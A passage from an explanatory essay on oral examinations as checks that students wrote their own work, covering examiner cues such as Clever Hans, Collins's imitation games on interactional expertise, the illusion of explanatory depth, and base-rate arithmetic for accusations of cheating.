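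Universities usually respond to disability with extra time, often 25 per cent. Hurst points out that extra time doesn't help with a silent block or the pressure of performing live. Hurst also opposes excusing students altogether, since they would lose the chance to build communication skills. The simplest proposed reform is to delete phrases like "polished delivery" from mark schemes unless the course teaches public speaking. This seems clearly right for a check on coursework, where examiners aren't supposed to mark delivery.

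Another proposal, letting students record a presentation and answer questions later in writing, is harder to accept. Hurst believes it would still protect against AI use, but a student who has an hour to answer a question can ask a chatbot. A supervised conversation with no time limit, in which the student may type some answers, would remove much of the pressure without giving students that opportunity.

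### Help from the questioner

In 1904 people in Berlin crowded into a courtyard to watch a horse called Hans do arithmetic. His owner, the retired schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten, asked questions, and Hans tapped out the answers with a hoof. A commission of 13, including a circus manager and a zoologist, found no trickery. Hans could also answer strangers when von Osten was away.

Oskar Pfungst, a psychologist, then varied what the questioner knew and what the horse could see, and described the results in a 1907 book, translated into English as *Clever Hans*. When the questioner knew the answer and stood in view, Hans was right about nine times in ten or better. When the questioner didn't know the answer, or Hans couldn't see the questioner, he was right less than one time in ten.

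Pfungst eventually saw that Hans was responding to his questioners' movements. After asking a question, people leaned forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they relaxed, their heads rose by a millimetre or so, and he stopped. Pfungst then took the horse's place in a laboratory, asked people to think of a number, and tapped until he saw the movement. About nine in ten of them made it without knowing. Pfungst made the same movements himself and couldn't suppress them, even after he had discovered what they were.

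Hans the horse passed his examination only because the questioner supplied all the knowledge. Nobody cheated, and his owner, von Osten, sincerely believed in the horse's ability. A student can do something similar in a viva. Asked which average she used, she says "the mean", sees the examiner's eyebrows move, and adds "or rather, the median". Examiners can also give the answer away in words. If one asks, "So you used the median because of the outliers?", the student only has to say yes.

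Interviewers in spoken language tests commonly help candidates. In *Interlocutor support in oral proficiency interviews*, Anne Lazaraton (1996) found interviewers supplying words, finishing candidates' sentences, drawing conclusions for them and rewording questions so that they only had to agree. In *Interviewer variation and the co-construction of speaking proficiency*, Annie Brown (2003) compared one candidate's interviews with two different interviewers. The interviewers differed in how they organized topics, what kinds of questions they asked and how they reacted to what she said. Raters judged her a more effective and willing communicator in one interview than in the other.

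That candidate could speak English, unlike Hans, who couldn't do arithmetic. Her interviewers affected how much of her ability she showed. Help from an examiner can therefore prevent a false fail as well as cause a false pass, and an examiner who gives no help isn't necessarily the fairest. A useful test is whether the prompt contains any of the answer. "Can you say a bit more about that?" contains none of it and may get a nervous student talking, whereas the question about outliers includes the reason she was supposed to give.

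An examiner's discouragement can also reveal that an answer is wrong. *Stakeholder perspectives on the Emirati board comprehensive clinical examination* quotes a candidate whose stress rose because the examiner kept asking "are you sure?", and an official observer who found examiners' comments "sometimes leading". If examiners ask "are you sure?" only after wrong answers, students learn when to change their minds. Asking it after right answers as well removes that clue and shows whether students can defend what they said.

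Pfungst's remedy was to use a questioner who didn't know the answer. A university could do the same: someone who hasn't read the essay could read out the questions, and the teacher could mark the recording. But that person couldn't follow up a weak answer, and the chance to follow up is the main reason for holding a viva.

### Making sense of nonsense

People need very little information to feel that they have got to know someone, and examiners often say that they can tell within a few minutes whether a student knows the material. In *Belief in the unstructured interview*, Jason Dana, Robyn Dawes and Nathanial Peterson (2013) had students interview other students and predict the interviewees' grades for the coming term. Some interviewers could ask only yes-or-no or either-or questions, and half of their interviewees secretly answered by a rule unrelated to the truth.

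Under the rule, the answer was yes if the first letters of the question's last two words came from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise. A student asked "Do you usually study in groups?" would say yes, since I and G are both in the first half. The same student asked "Do you prefer working alone?" would say no, since W and A are in different halves. The interviewer would then have a consistent picture of a sociable person, although the spelling of the questions determined both answers.

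None of the interviewers reported noticing the random answers. Those who had received them felt they had got to know the person at least as well as those who had received honest answers. In a later experiment, people who only watched an interview with random answers were fooled about as easily. Another group, asked what information they would like for making predictions, preferred a random interview to no interview.

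The interviews also made predictions less accurate. Each interviewer predicted the grades of two students, one they had met and one they hadn't, and had both students' previous grades. The predictions correlated with actual grades at 0.61 for the students they hadn't met, but only 0.31 for those they had. Previous grades alone would have given 0.65. Dana and colleagues call this dilution, because useless information weakened the influence of useful information. A teacher checking an essay may have drafts, a version history and the student's marks in supervised tests, and could make the same mistake by giving more weight to five minutes of conversation.

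The experiment applies less well to questions that have right answers. Someone who randomly answers five yes-or-no questions about a statistics project will get them all right only about 3 per cent of the time, and an examiner who knows the project will notice the mistakes. The danger is greater with questions such as "Did you find the topic difficult?" or "Did you think about other approaches?", because an examiner who already suspects the student can make either answer fit that suspicion.

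A good speaker can also fool experts when the subject is outside their own field. For *The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973), Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor to speak as "Dr Myron L. Fox" on mathematical game theory and the education of doctors. They coached him to be warm and funny and to fill the talk with invented words, contradictions and conclusions that didn't follow. He spoke for an hour, then answered questions in the same way for half an hour. In all, 55 psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers, teachers and administrators saw him live or on film. Most of their ratings were favourable, nobody spotted the hoax, and one person said they had read Dr Fox's publications.

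People have drawn stronger conclusions from this study than it supports. It had no comparison lecture, so nobody knows how the audiences would have rated the same actor giving a sensible one. The audiences also knew little about game theory, and the questionnaire never asked whether they had learned anything. Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad (2014) showed the original film to several groups of students and added that question. The students still enjoyed the lecture and rated it well, but they didn't believe they had learned from it.

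Other researchers varied expressiveness and content separately. Abrami, Leventhal and Perry (1982) reviewed a dozen such experiments and found that an expressive manner had a large effect on students' ratings of a lecturer and a small one on how much they learned. The pattern was roughly reversed for the amount of content. Marsh and Ware (1982) reanalysed some of the data and found that expressiveness mattered less when students had a reason to learn the material. The listeners in all these experiments were judging a teacher, which is a more forgiving task than examining a student. But in an examination too, the same listener can give quite different answers to "How good was she?" and "What did she say that was correct?" A false pass is most likely when the examiner asks only the general question and doesn't know the subject well enough to ask the specific one.

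### What structure, separate scoring and training can fix

Employers have tested structured questioning far more thoroughly than universities have. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett et al., 2022) re-examined decades of studies comparing interview scores with later job performance. The average correlation was 0.42 for structured interviews, the highest of any selection method considered, and 0.19 for unstructured ones. On the usual bell-curve assumptions, someone who scores in the top half of a structured interview has about a 64 per cent chance of being in the top half of performers. For an unstructured interview the chance is about 56 per cent, only slightly better than the 50 per cent expected by chance alone.

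An influential 1998 review had put the figures at 0.51 and 0.38. The difference comes from a statistical correction. Researchers adjust the correlation upwards because they see job performance only for the people an employer hired, who tend to have interviewed well. Sackett and colleagues argued that the usual adjustment was too large because many of the original studies had tested people already in the job, who had not been chosen by that interview. Oh, Le and Roth (2023) replied that existing employees have usually been through some kind of selection too, so leaving out the correction makes the figures too low. The dispute continues, mostly over the size of the correlations, but structured interviews have the higher correlation either way.

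Results vary widely around these averages. Sackett and colleagues estimated that most structured interviews fall between 0.18 and 0.66, so a poor one may do no better than a typical unstructured one. Structured and unstructured interviews differ in several ways, including their questions, scoring and often the training of the interviewers, so the comparison can't show which of these explains the difference in results. It also concerns future job performance, not whether someone understands an essay.

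Fixed questions work best against errors in how examiners ask questions. An examiner who likes a student can't give her easier questions, and putting the permitted prompts in writing too leaves less room for leading ones. Fixed questions should also reduce the problem that Roberts and colleagues described, provided that each question makes clear what kind of answer is expected. But they don't prevent errors caused by a student's delivery. Every surgeon in the film study by Burchard and colleagues heard the same examiner ask the questions, and dress still influenced the scores.

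Separate scoring can mean marking each answer before asking the next, or having different examiners mark different answers. The first makes it harder for a strong ending to erase a weak start, although the examiner still remembers the start. The second stops a halo effect in one examiner from influencing every mark. Marking from a transcript goes further because it removes accent, dress, posture and pauses. It also lets a colleague see any leading questions the examiner asked. But a transcript doesn't hide unfamiliar conventions of talk, and automatic transcription can garble the speech of the students it is supposed to protect.

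Training has the least evidence behind it. The Hamburg raters had a four-hour session with practice runs and written descriptions of each level of performance, but their first impressions still correlated substantially with their ratings. Most of the examiners in the accent trial had received equality training, and about half had received unconscious bias training, but without an untrained comparison group Kozato and colleagues can't tell whether the training produced the equal scores. *Guidelines* recommends watching for long enough and judging what the student observably did, which is sensible and fairly easy to teach. Training can probably also stop examiners from asking leading questions, but it is less likely to stop the small head movements that Pfungst couldn't control in himself.

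If a student freezes or blocks for most of a five-minute viva, even a perfectly fair examiner has very little to mark. Better marking cannot fix this, so the student needs another chance to answer, on another day or in another form.

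## Knowledgeable talk without the ability to do the work

An examiner who ignores accent, dress and confident manner can still pass someone who can't do the work, because some people give good answers about work they have never done. The best-documented case is Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University who has spent decades among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. Those physicists couldn't tell his answers to technical questions from a colleague's.

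### Two kinds of expertise

Collins first interviewed gravitational wave physicists in 1972. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he went to nearly all their conferences and talked physics with them over coffee, lunch and dinner. In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2017) readily admits that he could not do their calculations, contribute to their papers or help build their apparatus.

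He called what he had acquired interactional expertise, or fluency in the language of a specialist field. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the field's work, such as building a detector or analysing its data. People with contributory expertise normally have interactional expertise too, because they have to understand colleagues who do different work. For example, someone who designs mirror suspensions has to understand the people who analyse signals.

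Fluency in this sense is much more than knowing the jargon. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, argues that it enables people to make sound technical judgements, and that managers of large scientific projects and reviewers of research papers depend on it. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, reproduce an argument from 2000 between Collins and Barry Barish, then director of the LIGO gravitational-wave project. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced the noise far enough, so the extra length of the full-size, 4-kilometre detectors would give them the required sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had been using power recycling, a technique for increasing the light inside the instrument. It hadn't, but the full-size detectors would need it. Collins then asked whether adding it could introduce new noise. Barish agreed that it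 could, but thought such noise was a technical nuisance rather than a fundamental obstacle.

An examiner listening to this would be right to conclude that Collins understood the detector, but wrong to conclude that he could build one. Collins and Evans say that conversation can teach people to understand a practice but not to do it. They also conjecture that someone with enough interactional expertise could match a full practitioner in any test that uses language alone, though they call this bold and say it may be wrong. If it is right, no examiner could tell the two apart by talking to them, however long the conversation lasted.

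### Seven questions by email

Collins tested himself with an imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a genuine member of a group from someone pretending to be one. A gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions and emailed them, through an intermediary, to Collins and another physicist in the field. Nine more gravitational-wave physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing one set came from Collins. Seven said they couldn't tell which was his, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

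A news agency report from the time, *Faking it for physicists* (2006), gives the same figures for the nine judges as Collins, but the blog post *faking versus making* wrongly says that all but one took the sociologist for the physicist. Only two did, which is weak evidence that he seemed more like a physicist than the physicist did, since two people guessing at random would both pick him a quarter of the time. The stronger result is that none of the nine correctly identified the sociologist.

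*Nature* covered the test under the headline "Sociologist fools physics judges". Collins objects to any suggestion of a hoax, because he answered from genuine understanding.

The rules favoured Collins in several ways. He and Evans explain that the questions could not involve mathematics or personal history, such as who had supervised someone's doctorate. The organizers edited out obvious signs of style, and the judges had to concentrate on the substance of the answers. The judges also compared Collins with only one physicist. *The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) points out that the difference is harder to see in such a comparison if the genuine expert's answers are less than ideal.

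The ban on mathematics drew the sharpest criticism. *Spot the physicist*, a Physics World review of a book by Collins and Evans, argued that a mathematical problem would easily have exposed the sociologist. Collins and Evans had defended the ban by saying that physicists don't do mathematics in meetings or when they review papers, and that many hardly need it. The reviewer asked an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who said mathematics was central to his work.

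The ban was reasonable because Collins was testing what a person can learn from talk alone. But an examiner who wants to know whether a candidate can do physics should ask the kind of question the rules excluded.

The judges also read finished answers and, unlike examiners in a viva, couldn't ask follow-up questions. Collins coped well with a live technical discussion in his argument with Barish, which suggests that a few such questions wouldn't have caught him. Asking him to calculate the noise would probably have worked better.

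### The second test

By about 2015 Collins was attending roughly one physics meeting a year and suspected that his expertise had faded. A Cardiff physicist wrote eight new questions, including whether a detector could separate two overlapping signals a second apart and how ten times more laser power would change a detector's sensitivity at different frequencies.

This time nine people answered. They were Collins, three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers or astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. The markers saw the 72 answers in random order and gave each between 1 ("does not know GW physics") and 4 ("knows GW physics"), so totals could range from 8 to 32. These are the average totals:

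| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by two other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The specialists rated Collins close to their own colleagues and well above everyone else. The astronomers and astrophysicists were the closest this test had to bluffers, though they were far from ignorant. The one who did best had picked up the subject from seminars, committee papers and popular science articles. Even so, the group averaged only 2.4 per answer, just above the mark for "unconvincing". The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that a scientific education and a general acquaintance with the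 subject aren't enough to convince a specialist.

They may be enough with a different examiner. The two social scientists who didn't know Collins's work gave every group between 17 and 20, with Collins highest. Collins later asked two physicists from another university to mark the answers. One gave every group between 17 and 19, while the other gave the specialists 25 and everybody else, including Collins, 18 or 19. The second physicist was the only marker outside the field who clearly separated Collins from the specialists, and Collins wonders whether his style gave him away.

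A university that adds a second examiner to make its vivas more reliable should choose one who knows the subject, because a colleague from a neighbouring department may be unable to tell a knowledgeable answer from a merely plausible one.

Collins lost some marks because his knowledge was out of date. One question was what noise a detector would avoid by being underground. He thought the main problem was wind, which changes the density of the air and so its gravitational pull on the mirrors. That had been the accepted view a decade earlier, but physicists had since concluded that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more. He was so sure of his answer that at first he thought the physicists had it wrong.

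He also marked the answers four months after writing his own eight, and he recognized only two of those. Students may likewise fail to recognize their own sentences from last term.

### Colour, blindness and a lifetime of talk

Collins, Evans and colleagues also tried imitation games with people who couldn't have the relevant experience. In *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006), they concluded that judges couldn't distinguish people well versed in a group's language from its full members, but could pick out people who didn't know the language well. Colour-blind people, for example, had heard others talk about colour all their lives, and they passed as people with normal colour vision.

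Collins reports that blind people passed as sighted in 86 per cent of games, while sighted people passed as blind in only 13 per cent. Blind people constantly talk with sighted people, but few sighted people spend much time talking with blind people. The judges wrote their own questions, typically six to eight, and could read the answers to each before choosing the next, so a lack of follow-up questions can't easily explain the blind players' success.

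Arsal and colleagues note that some people in the blindness experiment played more than one role, and that the analysis wrongly treated their results as independent. In their own version, eight blind and eight sighted people described what they think about when crossing a street, once truthfully and once pretending to belong to the other group. New judges then read the transcripts one at a time. The results again supported the idea that people can acquire this knowledge by immersing themselves in a group. Other research suggests that they acquire real understanding along with the vocabulary. In *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, Barratt (2021) describes a study that compared 20 people blind from birth with 19 sighted people and found that the blind participants had gained a rich understanding of colour through language.

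All these successful imitators had years of conversation behind them. Their results show that good answers don't establish practical skill, but not that an ignorant person can bluff through an examination. A student who spent the previous evening with a chatbot is far less prepared than Collins was, but her task is easier because she only has to discuss one essay and can guess many of the questions.

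### The illusion of explanatory depth

Many people who can't explain something don't know that they can't. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this in 2002 and called it the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as a zip or a can opener. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of these things, in which each step caused the next. They then tried to answer a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again.

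Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain a mechanism. They had overestimated themselves more about mechanisms than about film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Researchers have since found this overestimation in children and experts.

This supports asking how something works, because a step-by-step explanation can expose gaps that a general question misses. A student who sincerely believes she understands her statistics project may discover that she doesn't when she has to explain how the test gets from the data to its result. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may believe they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI system.

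The wording of the question matters. Kling, in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, quotes a study by Philip Fernbach and colleagues in which explaining how political policies worked weakened people's illusion that they understood them, but listing reasons for supporting the policies didn't. A student can answer "Why did you use the median?" with a list of reasons, but answering "Why does one huge income move the mean so much and the median so little?" requires explaining a mechanism. Students can also misunderstand "How does it work?" *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone asking this about a wireless speaker, who usually wants to know how to connect it, not how radio waves carry the sound. A student asked the same question about a statistical test may describe which buttons to press.

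This research should be applied to vivas with caution, for two reasons. First, a lower rating may partly reflect a general loss of confidence, since *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports that explaining something unrelated can also expose the illusion. Second, participants were judging themselves, so their ratings show that explaining can reveal a gap to the speaker, but not that a listener would notice it. A speaker who notices a gap may cover it with a smooth phrase.

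A listener may share the illusion. Collins and Evans observe that a clear account of a science can leave people feeling that they understand it when they don't. An examiner with only a rough idea of the mechanism could accept an equally rough explanation. An examiner who writes down the necessary steps before the viva can check the answer against them, much as Rozenblit and Keil's participants could check theirs against expert explanations.

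### Questions that require doing something

Collins could explain a mechanism without being able to do the work. To test whether someone can do the work, the examiner has to ask them to do some of it and check the result.

Suppose a student's project reports the median income of five workers who earn £18,000, £20,000, £22,000, £24,000 and £116,000. The median is £22,000 and the mean is £40,000. If the examiner asks why she preferred the median, she can say that extreme values hardly affect it, but she may have memorized that answer. The examiner can instead ask her to remove the highest earner and recalculate. The mean and the median both become £21,000, and she should be able to explain why the mean fell so much further than the median.

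The person being examined needs to make the change herself, because predicting its effect in words is a weaker test. Collins's second test included a "what if" question about laser power, and he did well on that test overall. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, students who had delegated their program to an AI agent also predicted the effect of a change about as well as the others.

A second kind of task is to derive a step. The examiner could raise the top income by £100,000 and ask the student to work out the new mean and median. The total rises by £100,000, so the mean of five incomes rises by £20,000. The median stays at £22,000 because the middle worker still earns the same. In a physics viva, the step might be a line of algebra from the candidate's own thesis.

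The examiner can also plant an error and ask the student to find it. In the income project, this could be the claim that half the workers earn more than £40,000, when only one does. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, give a harder example. They asked several language models to write up a supposed LIGO detection of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of 10. A neutron star can't exceed about 2.5 solar masses, and a system with such a heavy black hole would produce a signal too low in frequency for LIGO to detect. Only one or two of the models flagged the first problem, and none flagged the second.

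However, the request was to write up the finding, not to check it. A student might also politely accept a false statement from an examiner, so it is fairer to say beforehand that something is wrong. Collins wrote the question himself, which shows that a person can recognize this kind of error without being able to do the field's work. Finding an error that requires calculation or testing is better evidence of practical skill.

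Essays need different tasks. For an essay on the causes of the First World War, the examiner could give the student a short document she hasn't seen and ask her to revise a paragraph of her essay to take account of it. She would need paper, the essay and a few uninterrupted minutes. This leaves less time for other questions.

Whether a course needs such tasks depends on what its mark certifies. Collins deserved to pass if the mark is for understanding gravitational-wave physics, but if employers will rely on it as evidence that he can analyse the data, the course should require him to do some data analysis.

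## Detection: what a failed answer shows, and how often it misleads

When a student can't recalculate her own median or find a planted error, her teacher may suspect that she didn't do the work. That suspicion is more likely to be right when many students didn't do the work, and when those who did rarely fail such questions.

### From a failed answer to an accusation

Suppose a teacher questions 100 students about their projects. Ten didn't do the work, and nine of those ten fail the questioning. Of the 90 who did the work, 30 also fail, because they are nervous, have forgotten the details or never fully understood them. That makes 39 failures. If the teacher accuses all 39 of handing in someone else's work, she is right about nine of them, or 23 per cent.

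The questioning catches 90 per cent of the students who didn't do the work (its sensitivity) and clears 67 per cent of those who did (its specificity). Ten of the 100 students didn't do the work, so the base rate is 10 per cent. Of the students who fail the questioning, 23 per cent didn't do the work (the positive predictive value). People easily confuse sensitivity with predictive value. A teacher who hears that questioning catches 90 per cent of cheats may conclude that a student who fails it is 90 per cent certain to have cheated.

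If only one in ten of the 90 students who did the work fail, 9 of the 18 accusations are correct. For 95 per cent of accusations to be correct, no more than about one in 190 such students could fail.

These rates are illustrative because nobody has measured them for a university viva. About a third of the Finnish beginners struggled to explain programs they had submitted, but nobody knows how many of those students had copied.

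A pass tells the teacher more. In the first version of the example 61 students pass, and 60 of them did the work.

The result also changes if the teacher only wants to know who understands the project. Some of the 30 got their projects working by trial and error and don't understand them. Their performance is unearned too, so it is correct to fail them. If 20 of the 30 don't understand their projects and the other ten froze, and the nine who didn't do the work don't understand it either, then 29 of the 39 failures are correct, or 74 per cent. A failed answer can therefore justify a low mark for understanding far more often than a charge of cheating.

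Published base rates for bought or borrowed work range from about 3 to 20 per cent, depending heavily on how researchers ask. *Authorship Verification Using Cloze Test with Large Language Models* (Foltýnek, Kancko and Rychlý, 2025) cites a review of 54,514 students, in which an average of 3.5 per cent admitted to submitting an essay from a commercial service. It also cites a Czech survey that counted essays by friends and relatives and found a rate of 19.7 per cent. The University of Western Australia's *1 in 10 university students getting away with online cheating* points out that people tend to under-report bad behaviour even in anonymous surveys. An Australian study designed to avoid this problem estimated the rate at about one in ten. Chatbots have probably raised it since.

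The table gives the share of failing students who would be correctly accused, assuming questioning always catches nine in ten of the students who didn't do the work.

| Students who didn't do the work | If a third of the others fail | If one in ten of the others fail | If one in a hundred of the others fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100 | 8% | 22% | 74% |
| 10 in 100 | 23% | 50% | 91% |
| 20 in 100 | 40% | 69% | 96% |
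| 50 in 100 | 73% | 90% | 99% |

A reliability coefficient can't supply sensitivity or specificity, because researchers calculate it from the marks of ordinary candidates. Suppose 95 students who wrote their essays score between 60 and 80, in an order that changes with every examiner, while five who didn't write theirs score below 30. Reliability among the 95 is close to zero, but a pass mark of 45 catches all five and nobody else. If examiners instead agree perfectly on a ranking in which the students who bought their essays and studied them come near the top, reliability is 1 but the questioning catches none of them. To find sensitivity and specificity, researchers have to know who did the work and count how many students in each group fail.

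### Studies in which researchers knew the truth

Hardly any research on oral questioning meets that condition. The closest is an experiment at Deakin University in Australia, where researchers paid students to cheat in a viva. The markers spotted the cheating every time, according to CRADLE's *Academic integrity, assessment security and digital assessment* (2020), a briefing from Deakin's assessment research centre. The researchers hadn't tried to publish the study because the result looked "too good to be true" and they wanted to repeat it first. Dawson, one of the researchers, also said it needed follow-up in the slides *Academic integrity vs (?) assessment security*. The study still seems to be unpublished.

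Neither account reports how many students took part or how often the markers accused someone who hadn't cheated. Perfect detection means little without the second figure, because a marker who accuses everyone also catches every cheat. If the study was small, luck could also explain the result. For example, markers who normally catch three-quarters of cheats would catch ten out of ten about one time in 18. Paid volunteers also have less reason to prepare than students whose degrees are at stake.

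Survey evidence is less encouraging. An Australian study compared how often students reported cheating with how often staff reported catching it. The low detection rates in practical and oral exams particularly concerned the researchers, according to Times Higher Education's *Cheats ‘exploiting false sense of security’ in exams*. Those figures cover cheating during the exam itself, so they provide little evidence about whether a viva can expose a bought essay.

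Balepur and colleagues found that students who delegated their program to an AI agent scored more than 0.8 standard deviations below students who wrote more of it themselves. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a pass mark that fails one in ten of the students who wrote more of their code will fail roughly a third of those who delegated it. To fail nine in ten of the delegating students while still failing only one in ten of the others, the gap would have to be about 2.6 standard deviations. A student who never opened a bought essay might be that far behind, but one who spent an hour steering an AI agent probably isn't, and for her the 90 per cent in the worked example is much too optimistic.

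The most precise error rates come from a written test. In a cloze test, a person fills in words deleted from a text, and authors should do better than strangers. Two experiments in the 1980s deleted every fifth word. Authors did better, but in one of the experiments non-authors still restored about 60 per cent of the words from context, too many for the test to avoid both failing authors and passing non-authors. Foltýnek and colleagues used a language model to choose harder gaps. They deleted nouns that the model ranked between second and twentieth among the words likely to fit, so that the missing word was plausible but not obvious. Each of 23 people took a ten-word test on their own thesis or essay and at least one on somebody else's. Authors restored 84 per cent of the words and non-authors 27 per cent.

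If each gap is an independent trial at those rates, and a score of four or lower counts as a failure, about 89 per cent of non-authors and fewer than one author in 500 would fail. If one in ten people tested is a non-author, about 98 per cent of those who fail would be non-authors. That is far better than anything in the table's first two columns, but it is calculated from averages, not from a count of people the test classified correctly. The gaps aren't independent, because someone with a poor memory will miss many of them. The non-authors were friends, colleagues and fellow students, who had no reason to study the text beforehand. A person can also restore a missing noun without understanding the argument around it.

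Both problems appeared when a Canadian course tried a commercial product based on the same principle. *How well do students know their writing?* (Quesnel and Stoesz, 2025) reports on Auth+, software that quizzes students on their own essays. It asks them to pick out their own sentences, distinguish them from altered versions and fill in missing words. The software flags anyone who scores below 75 per cent for investigation. It failed nine of the 23 computer science students who had scores for an eight-page term paper.

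Quesnel and Stoesz didn't know who had written the papers, but most of the nine students who failed had probably written their own. If one student in ten had not, that would be only about two of the 23. The students had also volunteered for a study of cheating software, which cheats would tend to avoid. Their scores had no detectable link with their grades or with the 28 warning signs of bought work that staff had checked for, but did correlate with how well they remembered a short passage about a bank robbery.

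The pass mark was part of the problem, because two mistakes in six questions were enough to fail. Even at the 84 per cent accuracy that authors achieved in the cloze study, about a quarter of genuine authors would fail.

In later laboratory experiments, the same research group assigned people to submit their own writing, another person's or a chatbot's, and controlled whether they could study the text beforehand. Preliminary results suggest that people who studied a text they had not written scored high enough to pass as its author. If that holds up, it is the most important finding from research where the true authorship is known, because students facing a viva have a strong reason to study what they submitted.

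### Judging lies and testing knowledge

With so little direct evidence, universities may look to research on lie detection. The standard summary is Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), which combined results from 24,483 people who judged, without special training or aids, whether others were lying. They were right 54 per cent of the time, identifying 47 per cent of lies and 61 per cent of truths. If an examiner asked each of the 100 students "Did you write this?" and judged their honesty equally well, she would accuse about 40 of them, and about 12 per cent of those accusations would be correct, compared with 10 per cent if she picked names at random.

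The 54 per cent partly reflects the design of these experiments, which almost always use equal numbers of lies and truths. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), a reanalysis of Bond and DePaulo's data, examines the implications of that design. People tend to believe each other, so their accuracy rises when lies are rare. If one statement in ten were a lie, the same judges would be right about 60 per cent of the time without being any better at spotting liars.

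People in these studies mostly had to go by the speaker's manner and story. An examiner has the essay, knows the subject and can check the answers, so a viva about content should do much better than 54 per cent. The figure is still a warning for examiners who rely on how a student looked when she answered. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) reports that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent (a correlation of 0.59). A struggling student who wrote her own essay will often seem incompetent, and an examiner could easily mistake that for dishonesty.

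Other researchers have tried to make liars easier to catch by changing the questions. In 2009 Aldert Vrij and colleagues interviewed pairs of people separately about a restaurant lunch that some pairs had eaten together and others had invented. The liars had prepared for obvious questions, but their accounts matched less well when the interviewer asked where things were in the room or had them draw its layout. By comparing partners' answers to the unexpected questions, the researchers could correctly classify up to 80 per cent of people, and drawings worked best.

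That method needs two people whose accounts the interviewer can compare. It might suit a group project, where a teacher could ask three students separately how they had split the work, but a student who wrote an essay alone has no partner. She also has a real essay to study, whereas the liars' lunch never took place. Even if the method correctly classified 80 per cent of both liars and truth-tellers, only 31 per cent of accusations would be correct if one student in ten were lying.

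The closest parallel to a viva is an airport screening method in which security agents question passengers' accounts of themselves instead of watching for signs of nerves. A woman who says she teaches in Leeds, for example, might have to say how she gets to the school. *Finding a needle in a haystack*, a 2015 paper by the psychologists Thomas Ormerod and Coral Dando, tested the method in a randomized trial at international airports. Agents who used it caught 66 per cent of deceptive passengers, compared with less than 5 per cent for agents who looked for suspicious behaviour.

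This supports asking about content, and chance is unlikely to explain so large a contrast. However, Ormerod and Dando sell the method through a company, which is a reason to want an independent trial. The comparison also concerns sensitivity, and a university needs specificity just as much. A truthful passenger has travelled to her workplace hundreds of times, but a truthful student may not have thought about her second source since October. An airport can also search the bag of a passenger who gives odd answers and let her fly if it contains nothing dangerous, whereas a university seldom has an equally quick and conclusive way to check who wrote an essay.

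### Whom to question

A university can question every student, a random sample or only those it suspects. The choice affects the base rate of cheating among those questioned, and therefore how likely it is that a student who fails cheated.

Questioning everyone singles nobody out and lets the teacher compare answers. If half the class stumbles on the same question, the question is probably bad. Questioning everyone also produces the most false fails, because nearly everyone questioned did the work. False fails matter less when the mark simply comes from the oral, as in Schaffer's class at Cornell, than when every bad answer starts an inquiry.

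Times Higher Education's *Can online oral exams prevent cheating?* (2023) describes an economics course that went from interviewing 354 students after an online exam to interviewing only the 90 who scored 70 per cent or more. This saves time and focuses on the students who would gain most from cheating. It can also miss a lot of bought work, because one study that CRADLE cites found that most purchased assignments weren't good enough to pass. Chatbots now write considerably better than that, so the filter may catch more than it once would have.

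In Times Higher Education in 2025, Duncan Brumby and three other researchers proposed that universities give vivas at short notice to a random sample of students, perhaps 10 per cent. The vivas would add to the existing practice of re-marking a selection of scripts to check that marking is consistent. Universities would present them mainly as a chance for students to show that they understand their work. A significant gap between a student's writing and answers would merit a response, but the proposal doesn't specify one.

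Sampling catches few cheating students on any one assignment. At the sensitivity in the worked example, a student who hands in one bought essay has a 9 per cent chance of both facing a viva and failing it. Over 20 separately sampled assignments, a student who buys every one has about an 85 per cent chance of failing at least once. But repeated sampling also makes students who do their own work more likely to fail a viva at some point. If they fail one viva in ten, 18 per cent of them will fail at least one over 20 assignments. If they fail a third of vivas, about half will.

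Universities that question only suspects start from a higher base rate. Aberystwyth University's *Interview to determine Authenticity of Work* allows an interview where staff suspect a student used an essay bank or AI software but can't find documents to prove it. If half of these suspects didn't do their own work, the last row of the table applies, and 73 or even 90 per cent of those who fail are correctly accused.

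This advantage depends on why staff became suspicious. Quesnel and Stoesz cite research suggesting that AI text detectors may be biased against people whose first language isn't English. Those students may also find a viva harder, so a detector can wrongly flag a student who then fails the viva for the same reason, and the failure seems to confirm the flag. Students under suspicion are also likely to be more nervous than those in a routine viva, and their examiner expects them to fail. A false-fail rate measured on a whole class would therefore underestimate the rate for these students.

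InDaily's *Cheating is rife and unis should ditch online assessments* (2022) describes Australian academics who warned students that they might be interviewed after an online exam, either at random or because their answers were suspicious. The interviews could check whether the right student had taken the exam and had worked alone.

### The live review

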